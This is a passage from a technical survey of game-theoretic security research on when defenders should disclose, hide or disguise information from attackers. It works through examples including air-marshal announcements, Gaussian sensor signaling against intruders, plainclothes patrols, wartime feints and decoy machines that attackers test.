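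Their main example concerns air marshals. Suppose nine marshals protect 20 equally important flights, so each flight has a marshal with probability 0.45. An attacker gains 1 on a flight without a marshal and loses 1 on a flight with one. His expected gain is 0.1, so he attacks. The defender loses 2 if the flight has no marshal and gains 1 if it has one, for an average of −0.65. One more marshal would be enough to deter him. Without one, the captain can still announce that a marshal is on board whenever this is true, and on nine of every eleven flights when it is not. The attacker then hears the announcement on 90 percent of flights, puts the probability of a marshal at one half, and does not attack. He attacks only the other 10 percent, which have no marshal, so the defender's average payoff rises to −0.2.

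Warnings also change the value of extra guards. Without warnings, more protection can hurt the defender. In one case, when a target is guarded 40 percent of the time, both sides get a payoff of 0.2, because the defender gains enough from catching attackers. At 60 percent, the attacker stays away and both get 0. With the best use of warnings, more protection never hurts the defender. The best allocation of guards may therefore differ from the best one without warnings, but it is no harder to find.

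### When to say nothing before he chooses

The marshal announcement works because the attacker has already boarded. If he could hear every flight's announcement before choosing, he could look for a flight without a marshal. Xu and colleagues leave open what happens when the attacker can watch several targets before deciding.

Rabinovich, Jiang and colleagues (2015), in *Information Disclosure as a Means to Security*, study an attacker who hears all the defender's messages before he picks a target. They show that if the defender's only secret is where its guards are, sending messages can't improve its outcome. Each message would leave the attacker facing some distribution of guards. The defender would do at least as well by using the distribution that is best for it every day and sending no messages.

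This argument fails if the defender also knows something it did not choose. In their example, there are two lowland pastures and two mountain pastures. Two rhinos graze each day in separate pastures, either both in the lowlands or both in the mountains. Suppose they choose the lowlands on 55 percent of days. A ranger tracks the rhinos by radio and guards one of their two pastures, chosen at random. A poacher gains 2 if he reaches an unguarded rhino, loses 1 if the ranger catches him, loses 0.5 if he finds no rhino, and gets 0 if he stays home. The ranger loses 10 for each successful attack.

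If the ranger never reveals where the rhinos are, the poacher goes to a lowland pasture. He expects to gain only 0.55 × 0.5 − 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.05, but the ranger loses 2.75 per day on average. She does better to sometimes tell him where the rhinos are. On 10 of every 100 days, she truthfully announces that they are in the lowlands. On the other 90 days she says nothing, and the rhinos are equally likely to be in either place, so the poacher expects to gain 0 and stays home. He attacks only after an announcement, and the ranger's average loss falls to 0.5 per day.

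Rabinovich and colleagues call their method "openly manipulative". The poacher knows that the ranger designed the announcements to influence him, but he still does at least as well by using them as by ignoring them. The researchers tested the method on about 2,500 random games with 15 targets. The benefit of disclosure was larger when the defender had more private states and smaller when the two sides' interests were more opposed. Xu, Freeman and colleagues later extended this approach to games where the attacker may also have private information.

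### Where secrecy still pays

Security engineers say that there is no security through obscurity, while a wartime slogan warned that loose lips sink ships. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, reconciles the two by asking how much a disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders:

| | Helps attackers little | Helps attackers a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps defenders a lot | Open source | Information sharing |
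| Helps defenders little | Public domain | Military |

Publishing a flaw in widely used software helps defenders because outsiders can suggest repairs and users learn that they need them. An army gains much less from publicity because it can tell its own units about a weakness privately and order them to fix it.

Swire also argues that secrecy helps less when attackers can try repeatedly. A hidden trap may catch the first intruder, but if intruders can easily return, they soon learn to avoid it. Attackers can repeatedly probe firewalls, mass-market software and encryption algorithms, so secrecy about how these work does not last. An attack on a military base takes substantial resources, and the attacker may get only one chance. *Security by Obscurity*, a blog post from Princeton's CITP, summarizes this part of the argument by saying that secrecy makes more sense when probing is impossible,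 expensive or pointless. Even where Swire favors disclosure, he would keep passwords and private keys secret.

Keeping a guard at the same hidden post works only until an attacker discovers it. Choosing the post at random each day holds up better under repeated attack, because an attacker who discovers today's post learns nothing about tomorrow's.

A defender may also have to hide facts about its targets. In *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, Powell (2007) considers a defender who knows how vulnerable a site is and must allocate resources before an attacker chooses where to strike. Spending more on a weak site makes an attack there less damaging, but it may also reveal to the attacker that the site is weak.

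Suppose an attack on site A succeeds either 30 or 90 percent of the time, with equal probability, and only the defender knows which. An attack on site B, which is just as valuable, succeeds 75 percent of the time. The defender has one patrol, which the attacker can see and which lowers the success rate by 10 points at either site. If the defender sends the patrol to A only when A is weak (the 90 percent case), an attacker who sees it there can infer that A is weak. He strikes A and still succeeds 80 percent of the time. If the patrol always goes to B, he learns nothing about A, where an attack succeeds 60 percent of the time on average. He strikes B and succeeds 65 percent of the time.

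Powell found that the defender generally pools in this way unless an additional unit of spending protects weaker sites more than stronger ones. A pooling defender can publish its allocation rule without revealing the secret, because the rule does not depend on it.

*Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games* (Guo, An and colleagues, 2017) describes a 2011 model by Jun Zhuang and Vicki Bier in which the defender sends a signal that may mislead the attacker about what type of defender it is, while its actual defenses stay hidden. According to Rabinovich and colleagues, Zhuang and Bier also pointed to many cases in which a defender benefits from revealing its security measures, in an earlier review of secrecy and deception.

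### Plainclothes police

Guo and colleagues compare secrecy with public commitment. In their model of secrecy, only the defender knows how many guards it has. It can disguise some of them, as police forces do with plainclothes officers, but it cannot show more than it has. The attacker sees how many guards are on display, infers what he can about the true number, and picks a target. Under public commitment, he knows both the true number and the probability of a guard at each target.

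In their example, a police station protects three districts with one patrol on half of all days and two on the others. The police lose 12 if an attack succeeds in district A or B and 2 if it succeeds in district C. They lose nothing if the attack meets a patrol, and the attacker gains whatever the police lose.

If the police commit publicly, on days with one patrol they divide its time equally between A and B and expect to lose 6. On days with two patrols, they cover A and B with probability 7/8 each and C with probability 1/4, and expect to lose 1.5 wherever the attacker strikes. The average over both kinds of day is 3.75.

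Now suppose the police always show one patrol and disguise the second when they have it. On two-patrol days, they cover A and B completely and leave C open. An attacker who sees one patrol works out that A and B are each covered 3/4 of the time on average. He expects 3 from attacking either and 2 from attacking C, so he attacks A or B. The police still lose 6 on one-patrol days but nothing on two-patrol days, so their average loss falls to 3. If the attacker knew that a second patrol was out, he would attack C.

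Guo and colleagues prove that in zero-sum games, hiding the number of guards is never worse for the defender than public commitment, however many guards the defender has. An attacker who doesn't know how many guards he faces has to choose one response to all the possibilities, and it may not be the best response to any of them.

The advantage can disappear when the game is not zero-sum. Suppose the police also gain 8 by catching an attacker in C. With two patrols and the same published coverage, the attacker is indifferent between the districts, and under the usual assumption about ties he goes to C. The police then expect 1/4 × 8 − 3/4 × 2 = 0.5, more than the 0 they get by hiding a patrol. A second theorem applies when the defender's possible numbers of guards are similar enough that the attacker would consider the same set of targets against each. There is then always an equilibrium with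 disguised guards in which the defender does no better than under commitment, however many guards it has.

Guo and colleagues compared secrecy with commitment in random games with 20 targets and one to eight guards. They varied a parameter that is 1 when the game is zero-sum and 0 when the two sides' payoffs are unrelated. On average, commitment did better than secrecy below about 0.93 and worse above it. Secrecy mattered most when the defender had unusually many or few guards, because the attacker was preparing for a number closer to the average. In a separate set of zero-sum games, the defender's strategy still performed well when the attacker misestimated the payoffs by up to 20 percent or chose a target at random up to 20 percent of the time.

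Guo and colleagues think these results help explain why police forces use both methods, since many security problems are close to zero-sum. They also doubt that real attackers can observe a defender's probabilities as precisely as the Stackelberg model requires.

However, the plainclothes strategy would still work if the police published their plans for both kinds of day, including the disguise of the second patrol. They only need to hide which kind of day it is, and the attacker will expect 3 from A or B and 2 from C. In general, a defender who can publish its full plan while hiding its number of guards does at least as well on average as it would under either arrangement that Guo and colleagues compare, because its plan can copy either one.

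## How does a defender compute what to disclose to an attacker who knows its rule?

The guard games had a few targets and a few possible messages. A sensor in a power grid or chemical plant instead reports numbers that can take any value, and an intruder can use these reports to plan an attack. The *deception-as-defense* framework of Sayin and Başar is a method for designing such reports. The sensor commits to a signaling rule, and the attacker, who knows the rule, estimates the state of the system from the signals and then acts.

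Sayin and Başar assume the attacker knows the defender's rule because advanced attackers eventually learn how a widely deployed defense works. Their companion paper, *Persuasion-based Robust Sensor Design Against Attackers with Unknown Control Objectives* (2019), discusses an earlier scheme that encodes sensor readings to help expose intruders who inject false data, but fails completely once an intruder discovers the encoding.

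In this framework, the defender tries to steer the attacker rather than just confuse him. For example, an intruder who has taken over a factory's controls may want to ruin one machine but keep everything else running so that nobody notices. Information that helps him keep the rest of the factory running also helps the owner. The defender therefore tries to give him the information he needs for the harmless part of his objective and nothing he could use for the rest. If the two sides' objectives are completely opposed, there is no harmless part, and the defender can only try to keep him ignorant.

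### Making one number look like another

Suppose a utility runs two substations. Let z be how far the load at the first is above or below normal, and t the same for the second. The two are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. An intruder wants to know z, so he chooses the estimate u that minimizes E(z − u)². The second substation is better protected, so the utility would rather have his estimate follow t and wants to minimize E(t − u)².

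| Signal | Intruder's best estimate of z | Intruder's error | Utility's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| z | z | 0 | 2 |
| t | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| z + t | 0.5z + 0.5t | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| z + 1.618t | 0.28z + 0.45t | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| z + 3t | 0.1z + 0.3t | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Because the intruder knows the rule, the utility cannot avoid all loss by sending t alone and having him mistake it for z. He would ignore t, since it contains no information about z. He pays attention to a mixture of the two because it contains some information about z, and he cannot separate the parts.

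If the signal is z + kt, his best estimate is the signal divided by 1 + k², and the utility's cost is

[(k − 1)² + 1] / (k² + 1).

This is lowest at k = (1 + √5)/2, or about 1.618. The intruder's resulting estimate of z follows t more closely than z, but it is still the best he can make, and he uses it because it cuts his error from 1 to 0.72.

Both sides do better if the loads tend to rise and fall together. With a covariance of 0.5, the best signal is z + 2.73t. The utility's cost falls to 0.13 and the intruder's error to 0.5.

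### Why no other signal does better

The utility could also round its readings, add random noise or use some complicated formula. To show that none of these would help, we can write its cost in terms of ẑ and t̂, the intruder's best estimates of the two loads. His action u is ẑ, so the cost is

E(t − ẑ)² = E(t²) − 2E(tẑ) + E(ẑ²).

His error in estimating t is uncorrelated with anything he can calculate from the signal, so E(tẑ) equals E(t̂ẑ). The cost is therefore

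1 + var(ẑ) − 2 cov(ẑ, t̂).

The signaling rule affects the cost only through H, the covariance matrix of the intruder's estimates. This matrix describes how his estimates vary from one signal to another, not how uncertain he remains after seeing one. The utility wants the two estimates to move together without ẑ varying much.

No signal can make an estimate vary more than the number it estimates. This is true of z, of t and of every weighted combination of them. In matrix notation, the condition is

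O ⪯ H ⪯ Σ,

where O is the zero matrix, Σ is the covariance matrix of the state, and A ⪯ B means that no combination has a larger variance under A than under B. For the two substations, let h be the variance of ẑ, g the variance of t̂ and c their covariance. Then h and g must lie between 0 and 1, and c² can exceed neither hg nor (1 − h)(1 − g).

For a given h, the utility has the most freedom to raise c when g = 1 − h. The covariance can then be as high as √(h(1 − h)), so the cost is at least

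1 + h − 2√(h(1 − h)).

The minimum is 0.382, at h = 0.276. The signal z + 1.618t achieves this minimum, so no rule of any kind can do better.

Tamura (2012), in *A Theory of Multidimensional Information Disclosure*, derived this kind of bound for any number of variables and proved that a linear signal reaches it when the state is normally distributed. Sayin and Başar prove that for a normal state, the defender can produce every matrix H between O and Σ by sending linear combinations of the state with independent noise added. It can therefore search for the best matrix instead of searching through all possible signaling rules:

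minimize Tr(HV) subject to O ⪯ H ⪯ Σ.

Here V is a matrix calculated from the two sides' objectives, and Tr(HV) multiplies each entry of H by the corresponding entry of V and adds up the results. In the example, V has 1 in the place for var(ẑ), −1 in both places for the covariance and 0 in the place for var(t̂). Finding the best H is a *semidefinite program*, which standard software solves efficiently. Sayin and Başar then give a formula for a signal that produces this H.

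If the defender sends only one signal, it can solve the problem without such software. As in the privacy game with the same mathematics, it splits the state into independent combinations that affect its cost separately. For the substations, these are z + 1.618t and 1.618z − t. If the intruder learns a share a of the variance of the first and a share b of the variance of the second, the utility's cost is

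1 − 0.618a + 1.618b.

The utility should therefore reveal the first combination exactly and hide the second completely. In Sayin and Başar's terms, the part of the cost that disclosure reduces is the aligned part of the objectives.

### When to reveal everything or nothing

Tamura shows that full disclosure is best if and only if disclosing no combination would hurt the sender, and silence is best if and only if disclosing none would help. Otherwise, the sender discloses some combinations and hides others. In one of Tamura's examples, a firm has two sales agents who each want to match their own local market but also want to act alike. If the firm cares enough about coordination, it should tell them only the average of the two market conditions. Miyashita and Ui (2023) use semidefinite programming for larger networks of receivers who respond to one another.

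Munif, Varma and Lasaulce (2026), in *Strategic Gaussian Signaling under Linear Sensitivity Mismatch*, study senders who want the receiver to react more or less strongly to the state than the receiver would like. Suppose the receiver estimates a number m, while the sender wants that estimate to equal am. The sender's cost is then

(1 − 2a) E(u²) + a constant,

where u is the receiver's estimate. A more informative signal makes u vary more, so the sender reveals everything if a is above 1/2 and nothing if it is below. For example, a sender who wants the receiver to react 60 percent as strongly as it would with full information does better by telling the truth than by saying nothing.

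A fixed bias, like the department's in the budget example, does not affect this choice, because no rule can change the receiver's average estimate.

A sender may want a strong reaction to one variable and a weak reaction to another. In an example from Munif and colleagues, the sender wants 80 percent of the full reaction to the first variable and 20 percent to the second. The variables have variances of 1 and 1.5. If they are independent, the sender discloses only the first. If their covariance is 0.3, the sender discloses the first minus about 0.12 times the second, so that the signal reveals less about the second.

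Munif and colleagues also consider noisy channels on which stronger signals cost more to send. A sender with a above 1/2 then stays silent if the cost per unit of signal power is at least

(2a − 1) × (variance of the state) / (variance of the noise).

With a = 0.8, a state variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.5, the cutoff cost is 1.2. Just below that cost, the sender uses only a very weak signal.

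### Not knowing who is listening

A sensor normally sends its readings to a legitimate controller that needs them, but it may not be able to tell when an intruder has taken over. *Secure Sensor Design Against Undetected Infiltration* (2018) looks for linear sensor outputs that limit the damage an intruder can do while interfering as little as possible with normal operation.

If the defender knows the probability of an attack, it can average the V matrices for the two cases, weighted by their probabilities, and solve the same problem as before. Suppose the utility's own controller also needs to know z, and the utility's cost is the controller's squared error when there is no intruder. The best signals are:

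| Probability of an intruder | Best signal | Cost if there is no intruder | Cost if there is one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | z | 0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | z + 0.12t | 0.01 | 1.74 |
| 0.25 | z + 0.41t | 0.15 | 1.15 |
| 0.5 | z + t | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | z + 1.618t | 0.72 | 0.38 |

When attacks are rare, a small change to the signal hardly affects the controller but reduces the damage from an intruder. Further protection hurts the controller more.

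Often the defender does not know the probabilities, or even what the attacker wants. Sayin and Başar then assume that the defender can list the possible kinds of attacker, and they look for the rule that performs best in the worst case. They include the legitimate controller on the list as another possibility.

Suppose a plant's pressure and temperature are independent and normal, each with variance 1. Attacker A wants to burst a pipe but has to keep the temperature steady to avoid being noticed. Attacker B is stealing the product and needs to keep the pressure steady. The table shows how the defender's cost changes when an attacker learns each quantity exactly:

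| | Learns the pressure | Learns the temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker A | +1 | −1 |
| Attacker B | −1 | 0 |

Revealing only the temperature lowers the defender's cost by 1 against attacker A and leaves it unchanged against attacker B. Revealing both quantities does the reverse. Neither rule is better than silence in the worst case. But the defender can also reveal the temperature exactly and the pressure with added noise of variance 1, which removes half of an attacker's uncertainty about the pressure, measured by variance. Its cost then falls by 0.5 against either attacker.

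Attacker A is more dangerous, but a defender who prepared only for A would hide the pressure entirely, which gains nothing if the attacker is B. Sayin and Başar likewise note that the best rule against the strongest attacker may not be the best rule in the worst case.

The example also shows why the defender may need to add noise to its signal in this problem. It would not need to if it knew the attacker's objective or the probability of each type. Without noise, the best linear signal here would reduce the worst-case cost by only a third. According to Sayin and Başar, a theorem of Blackwell's implies that some nonlinear rule without noise could do as well as the noisy one.

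To find the best rule, the defender assumes that one type is the costliest. It then solves a semidefinite program that minimizes its cost against that type, subject to the condition that no other type costs more. It repeats this for every type on the list and uses the rule with the lowest cost.

### States that change over time

Sayin and Başar extend Tamura's result to a state that evolves according to

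xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + wₖ,

where A is a fixed matrix and wₖ is new, normally distributed noise in each period. The attacker remembers earlier signals, so he starts each period with some knowledge of the current state. The condition on H becomes

AHₖ₋₁A′ ⪯ Hₖ ⪯ Σₖ,

where A′ is the transpose of A. The left-hand side is what he can predict from earlier signals, which the defender cannot make him forget.

For example, let the state be a single number with variance 1, and let each day's value be 0.8 times the previous day's plus noise. An attacker who learns today's value exactly can predict 0.8², or 64 percent, of the variance of tomorrow's. Suppose fully disclosing today's value would reduce the defender's loss today by 1, but fully disclosing tomorrow's value would increase its loss tomorrow by 2. Disclosing today's value would therefore increase tomorrow's loss by at least 1.28, which is more than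 the reduction today, so the defender should stay silent on both days.

The best rule is again linear. In each period, the defender sends certain combinations of the current state without noise and does not need earlier states. It has to compute the combinations for all periods together, because each disclosure limits what it can hide later.

### When the attacker is at the controls

So far the attacker has only estimated a state that he could not influence. An attacker who intercepts both the sensor's readings and the commands to the machinery can change the state and so affect what the sensor reports next, which may help him learn more. For instance, if a sensor reports only whether a tank is above 100 degrees, he could heat the tank to just under that limit, where he would learn much more about small changes from the reports.

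A linear signal prevents this kind of probing. If the attacker raises the temperature by 3 degrees, the signal changes by an amount he can calculate in advance, so he subtracts it and learns only what he would have learned anyway. Sayin and Başar use this property to replace the actual state with the state as it would have evolved without his actions, which reduces the problem to the earlier one. Because this method depends on linearity, they find the best rule among linear signals with noise but do not prove that it beats every nonlinear rule.

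Their calculation covers a fixed number of periods. *Continuous-time persuasion by filtering* (Bonesini, 2025) instead models a committed sender and a receiver who controls the state in continuous time and cares about long-run performance.

### When the sensor is imprecise

The defender may not observe the state exactly. Suppose the utility measures t correctly, but its reading of z contains an independent error with variance 1. If y is that reading, the best signal is y + 2t. The utility's cost rises from 0.38 to 0.5, and the intruder's error rises from 0.72 to 0.83.

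The method still works for linear signals with noise because the attacker's best estimate of the state is a linear function of his best estimate of the readings, so the defender can treat the readings as the state. If the state changes over time, the defender has to include all past readings, because the latest imperfect reading may not contain everything useful from earlier ones. The program therefore grows with each period.

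### When the numbers are not normally distributed

The condition O ⪯ H ⪯ Σ holds for every distribution, but some matrices that satisfy it may be impossible to produce if the state isn't normal. Suppose x₁ is standard normal and x₂ = (x₁² − 1)/√2. Both have variance 1, and they are uncorrelated because a high x₂ can come from either a high or a low x₁. The condition therefore permits the matrix that would result from revealing x₁ exactly while leaving the attacker's estimate of x₂ unchanged, but no signal can do this because anyone who knows x₁ can calculate x₂.

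The signal is impossible only if knowing x₁ would change the best estimate of x₂. Sayin and Başar say it is impossible whenever the two variables are uncorrelated but dependent, which is too strong. For example, if x₂ equals x₁ with its sign decided by a coin toss, the variables are uncorrelated but dependent, yet an attacker who knows x₁ still estimates x₂ as 0.

When the condition is too loose, the semidefinite program may give a cost that the defender cannot reach. The gap can be small. In one of Tamura's examples, with two independent, uniformly distributed variables, the program gives an upper bound of 0.1348 on the sender's gain, and the best linear rule achieves 0.1327.

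The gap can be larger when there are only a few possible states. Sayin and Başar (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion with State-Dependent Quadratic Cost Measures*, give the example of a prosecutor who wants the judge's estimate of what the evidence shows to match the prosecutor's own hunch. Both the evidence and the hunch point either to guilt, scored −1, or to innocence, scored 1. The evidence points to innocence in 70 percent of cases and the hunch in 50 percent, and they agree in 60 percent. The prosecutor's cost is the average squared difference between the hunch and the judge's estimate:

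| | Prosecutor's cost |
|---|---|
| Full disclosure | 1.60 |
| Silence | 1.16 |
| Best possible rule | 0.53 |
| Limit from the Gaussian program | 0.46 |

To find the best rule, Sayin and Başar replace H with a larger matrix that has a row and a column for each possible state. Each entry is the product of the judge's posteriors on two states, averaged over all signals. The prosecutor's cost is a linear function of these entries. With up to four states, as here, the exact answer comes from a semidefinite program that also requires every entry to be nonnegative. With more states, the program still gives a lower limit on the cost, which can be close to what is achievable. In an example with 100 states, a rule computed by another method came within about 0.015 of the limit.

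*STARDIS* (2026) uses a related approach to protect satellites. The defender chooses signals to minimize the attacker's expected payoff from his best attack, but the signals must remain plausible. The paper measures plausibility by the expected value of −log q, where q is the probability the attacker gives to the true state after seeing a signal, and this value must stay below a chosen limit. This is the reverse of a limit on leakage, because it prevents the defender from leaving the attacker too far from the truth. The defender can find its best rule by convex optimization, which keeps the calculation manageable.

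### An attacker with information of his own

Sayin and Başar assume that the attacker has no side information and leave the case where he does to future research. The assumption matters a great deal in the substation example, because an intruder who finds out t from another source can subtract 1.618t from the signal and learn z exactly. The utility's cost then rises to 2, twice what it would be if the utility had said nothing.

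Partial knowledge of t also weakens the defense. The next table assumes that the intruder has a noisy reading of t, which is normally distributed and independent of z. It compares the original signal with the best one of the form z + kt for a utility that knows how accurate his reading is:

| Share of t's variance he already knows | Cost of z + 1.618t | Best adjusted signal | Cost of the adjusted signal |
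|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | z + 1.62t | 0.38 |
| Half | 0.73 | z + 2.73t | 0.63 |
| Three quarters | 1.12 | z + 4.83t | 0.79 |
| All | 2 | None | 1 |

The original signal becomes worse for the utility than sending nothing once the intruder's reading explains more than about 69 percent of t's variance. A utility that knows how accurate his reading is can compensate by giving t more weight in the signal, so that what he still doesn't know about t continues to disguise z. If he knows t exactly, no signal helps, because the utility gains only when a signal makes his estimate of z move with t, and an intruder who knows t won't let it affect his estimate of z, which is independent of t.

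## What if the defender cannot commit, or the attacker tests its signals or lies back?

A utility that announces the signal z + 1.618t has to keep sending it. An intruder who trusts the announcement multiplies the signal by 0.276 to estimate z. If the utility could switch signals without his noticing, it would send 3.618t to make his estimate equal t exactly, as it wants, but an intruder who expected the switch would ignore the signal.

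Some senders have no incentive to deviate from their best rule. In the Gaussian privacy game, for example, the sender's best rule is also a Nash equilibrium. Most defenders do have an incentive to deviate, because their interests are more directly opposed to the attacker's.

### Talk between enemies

Schelling's observation that cheap talk changes nothing in a zero-sum game has a short proof if both sides are fully rational. Let v be the most the receiver can expect if it acts on the prior alone. The receiver can always ignore the messages, so it gets at least v in any equilibrium. The sender can always pick messages at random, with their usual frequencies but without looking at the state. These messages contain no information, so the receiver gets at most v however it responds. The sender's equilibrium strategy must be at least as good for the sender as random messages, and the sender's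 gain is the receiver's loss, so the receiver also gets at most v in equilibrium, and therefore exactly v.

The argument also applies to statements about intentions. If a defender moved its troops to whichever beach the invader named, the invader would name one beach and land at the other.

Yet such lies sometimes work. In 1944 the Allies used dummy equipment and fake radio traffic to suggest a landing at Calais, then landed in Normandy. In *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, Vincent Crawford (2003) treats the feint as a costless message because its cost was small compared with the stakes. He explains its success by assuming that some players reason imperfectly.

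Suppose the attackers gain 3 from attacking an undefended Calais, 2 from attacking an undefended Normandy, and nothing from attacking a defended beach. The defenders lose whatever the attackers gain. If everyone is fully rational, the attackers choose Calais 40 percent of the time, the defenders guard it 60 percent of the time, and the attackers expect to gain 1.2 with or without messages.

In Crawford's model, some defenders believe the message and others assume it is a lie and do the opposite. The naive attackers are each sure which kind of defender they face. They expect to fool him, so they all attack Calais, the better prize. Those who expect to be believed announce Normandy, and the rest announce Calais. Sophisticated players on both sides know how common each kind is and reason perfectly. For example, suppose there are 100 possible attackers and 100 possible defenders:

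| Attackers | Number | Defenders | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announce Normandy, attack Calais | 50 | Believe the message | 40 |
| Announce Calais, attack Calais | 30 | Do the opposite | 10 |
| Sophisticated | 20 | Sophisticated | 50 |

A sophisticated attacker does best to announce Calais and attack Normandy. The believers and the sophisticated defenders both guard Calais. The sophisticated defenders know that 20 of the 50 attackers who announce Calais will land in Normandy, but they lose only 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 on average by leaving Normandy open, and would lose 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 by leaving Calais open. The landing therefore succeeds against 90 of the 100 defenders, and the sophisticated attacker expects 1.8 instead of 1.2.

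Sophisticated defenders estimate the risk correctly but still lose Normandy, because they are guarding against the more numerous naive attackers. If most attackers were sophisticated, guarding Calais after every "Calais" message would no longer make sense. Crawford finds that sophisticated players then randomize in a way that protects even naive players from exploitation.

### Disguised patrols

In *When Can the Defender Effectively Deceive Attackers in Security Games?*, Nguyen and Xu ask how much a defender gains by disguising its patrols when it cannot commit to how it disguises them. For example, rangers might hide from poachers, or hire villagers to make an area look busier. The level of protection the attacker sees at each target may differ from the true level by up to a fixed amount.

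The answer depends on how the attacker reasons. A naive attacker believes what he sees. Suppose he gains 1 at an unguarded site, loses 1 if a guard catches him, and attacks unless the site appears to be guarded more than half the time. If all guards are visible, the defender can catch him at most 50 percent of the time, because he stays away when coverage is higher. If the defender can hide 10 percentage points of coverage, it can guard the site 60 percent of the time while appearing to guard it 50 percent of the time, and he will still attack. Nguyen and Xu prove that for any amount of hiding, however small, there are games in which a defender with one guard and that much hiding does better than one with unlimited visible guards.

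A more cautious attacker assumes that every target has as much hidden protection as possible. Against this attacker, a defender who uses disguise never does better than one with unlimited visible guards. Disguise can still help a defender with few guards, because the attacker overestimates the protection at targets where nothing is hidden.

The most sophisticated attacker works out what protection a defender would choose behind the appearance. Nguyen and Xu show that there is always an equilibrium in which he ignores the appearance and both sides play as if the patrols were invisible. Under mild conditions, he then does as well as he would if the defender committed openly, but the defender does worse, because disguising its patrols gives up the advantage of moving first.

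In simulated games with 100 targets, disguise gave the defender clear gains against the first two kinds of attacker but a substantial loss against the third.

### Rules that attackers see only in part

A rule can work even if many attackers never see it. In Korzhyk and colleagues' game, for example, the leader raises its payoff from 1 to 2.5 by committing to a coin toss between Top and Bottom. The toss lowers the leader's payoff by 0.5 on average, but the follower's switch from Left to Right raises it by 2.

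If the follower sees the rule only with probability s, the toss raises the leader's expected payoff by 2s, because followers who see the rule choose Right, but still lowers it by 0.5. The toss is therefore worthwhile if s is at least one quarter. Followers who cannot see the rule can do the same calculation, and if they also choose Right, the leader gets the full 2.5. If s is below one quarter, the leader always plays Top, everyone chooses Left, and the leader gets 1 again.

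Attackers may also see some aspects of a defense and not others. They may notice whether a guard is at the front gate, for example, but not which of two hidden posts he occupies when he isn't. Conitzer (2016), in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, assumes that the leader can build a reputation only for what others can observe. Among actions that look alike, it will always choose the one that pays it most. In Conitzer's example, the leader picks the row, and its payoff comes first:

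| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| a | 7, 0 | 2, 1 |
| b | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |
| c | 5, 0 | 0, 1 |
| d | 4, 1 | 1, 0 |

Without commitment, the leader plays a, the follower answers with B, and the leader gets 2. With full commitment, the leader plays a and b with equal probability, the follower chooses A, and the leader gets 6.5.

Now suppose the follower cannot tell a from b, or c from d. The follower would not believe a promise to play b, because a looks the same and always gives the leader a higher payoff. The leader can still promise to play either c or d half the time. In the best arrangement, the leader plays a and d equally often, and the follower plays A and B equally often. The leader then gets the same payoff from c and d, so it has no reason to secretly play c instead of d. Its payoff is 3.5.

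Conitzer shows that finding the best partial commitment is NP-hard even when the look-alike actions come in pairs. The problem becomes a linear program, which computers solve quickly, if a trusted mediator privately recommends an action to each side and later publishes what it told the leader.

### Reputation instead of a promise

A sender that deals with many receivers in turn may keep its word to protect its reputation. Best and Quigley (2016), in *Persuasion for the Long-Run*, ask whether such a reputation can replace commitment. In their example, a construction firm proposes one project after another to a series of mayors. A third of the projects are good for the city. The firm knows which ones and earns 1 for each approved project. A mayor approves a project if it is at least 50% likely to be good, and everyone later learns whether it was.

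If the firm could commit, it would recommend every good project and half of the bad ones, and mayors would approve two thirds of all projects. In a single encounter without commitment, mayors ignore the firm and approve nothing. Over many encounters, the firm can earn an average of 1/3 by always telling the truth, if mayors would stop listening after a lie. Honesty is worthwhile only if the firm values the next project at more than three quarters as much as the current one. Otherwise, the immediate gain from a lie would outweigh the future loss.

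The firm can't earn more than 1/3, however patient it is. It will lie about only some bad projects only if it is indifferent between lying and telling the truth; otherwise it would lie about all of them or none. A successful lie brings in 1 immediately, so it must also cost the firm 1 in future business. A firm that by chance never lied would therefore earn as much as one that did, and a firm that never lies earns at most 1/3. In equilibria with occasional lies, mayors ignore the firm for a while after each lie, which wastes good projects.

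Best and Quigley prove that reputation typically lets a sender do as well as it could with commitment only if the optimal rule is honest, meaning that the sender's information fully determines its message. A vague rule can be honest in this sense, as when an operator makes every machine answer slowly. A rule of giving a false warning on half of all unguarded days is not honest, because knowing that a day is unguarded doesn't determine whether the defender warns.

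The firm can solve this problem with a coin and a cup. Before each recommendation, it shakes the coin under the cup and looks at it without showing the mayor. It advises against a project only if the project is bad and the coin shows tails. After the mayor decides, she lifts the cup and records the result. As far as she could tell when deciding, the firm lied about bad projects at random, but afterwards anyone can check that it followed its rule. Mayors need to punish only real violations, so a patient enough firm earns the full 2/3. Cryptographic tools can do the same online by sealing a random number and revealing it later.

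The coin works this well only if everyone learns the true state afterwards. When receivers get only a noisy indication of it, Best and Quigley use a mediator that reviews the sender's record over long periods, so that a few unlucky results do not trigger a punishment. A large audience can also help, because a sender that advises many people at once can choose at random whom to mislead, and the audience can check together whether it lied more often than its rule allows.

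### Attackers who test the signals

Decoys often run on virtual machines, on which certain processor instructions take longer than on ordinary hardware. Attackers can time these instructions to look for decoys, and Pawlick and Zhu (2015), in *Deception by Design*, study how a defender fares when they do. In their numerical example, the payoffs are:

| | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks a real machine | 15 | −10 |
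| Attacks a decoy | −22 | 5 |
| Leaves a real machine alone | 0 | 1 |
| Leaves a decoy alone | 0 | 0 |

Suppose half the machines in a network are decoys and the defender makes all of them look like busy real machines. The attacker has a test that flags 80 percent of the decoys and 20 percent of the real machines. For a flagged machine, Bayes' rule gives

Pr(decoy | flag) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

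By the same calculation, an unflagged machine is a decoy with probability 0.2. The attacker expects to lose 14.6 by attacking a flagged machine and to gain 7.6 by attacking an unflagged one, so he attacks only the unflagged machines. Without the test, he would have expected to lose 3.5 on any machine and would have attacked none. The test lowers the defender's average payoff per machine from 0.5 to −3.4.

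With other proportions of decoys, the same test can make no difference or even help the defender:

| Share of decoys | Attacker without the test | Defender's payoff | Attacker with the test | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Attacks all | −8.5 | Attacks all | −8.5 |
| 20% | Attacks all | −7.0 | Follows the test | −6.0 |
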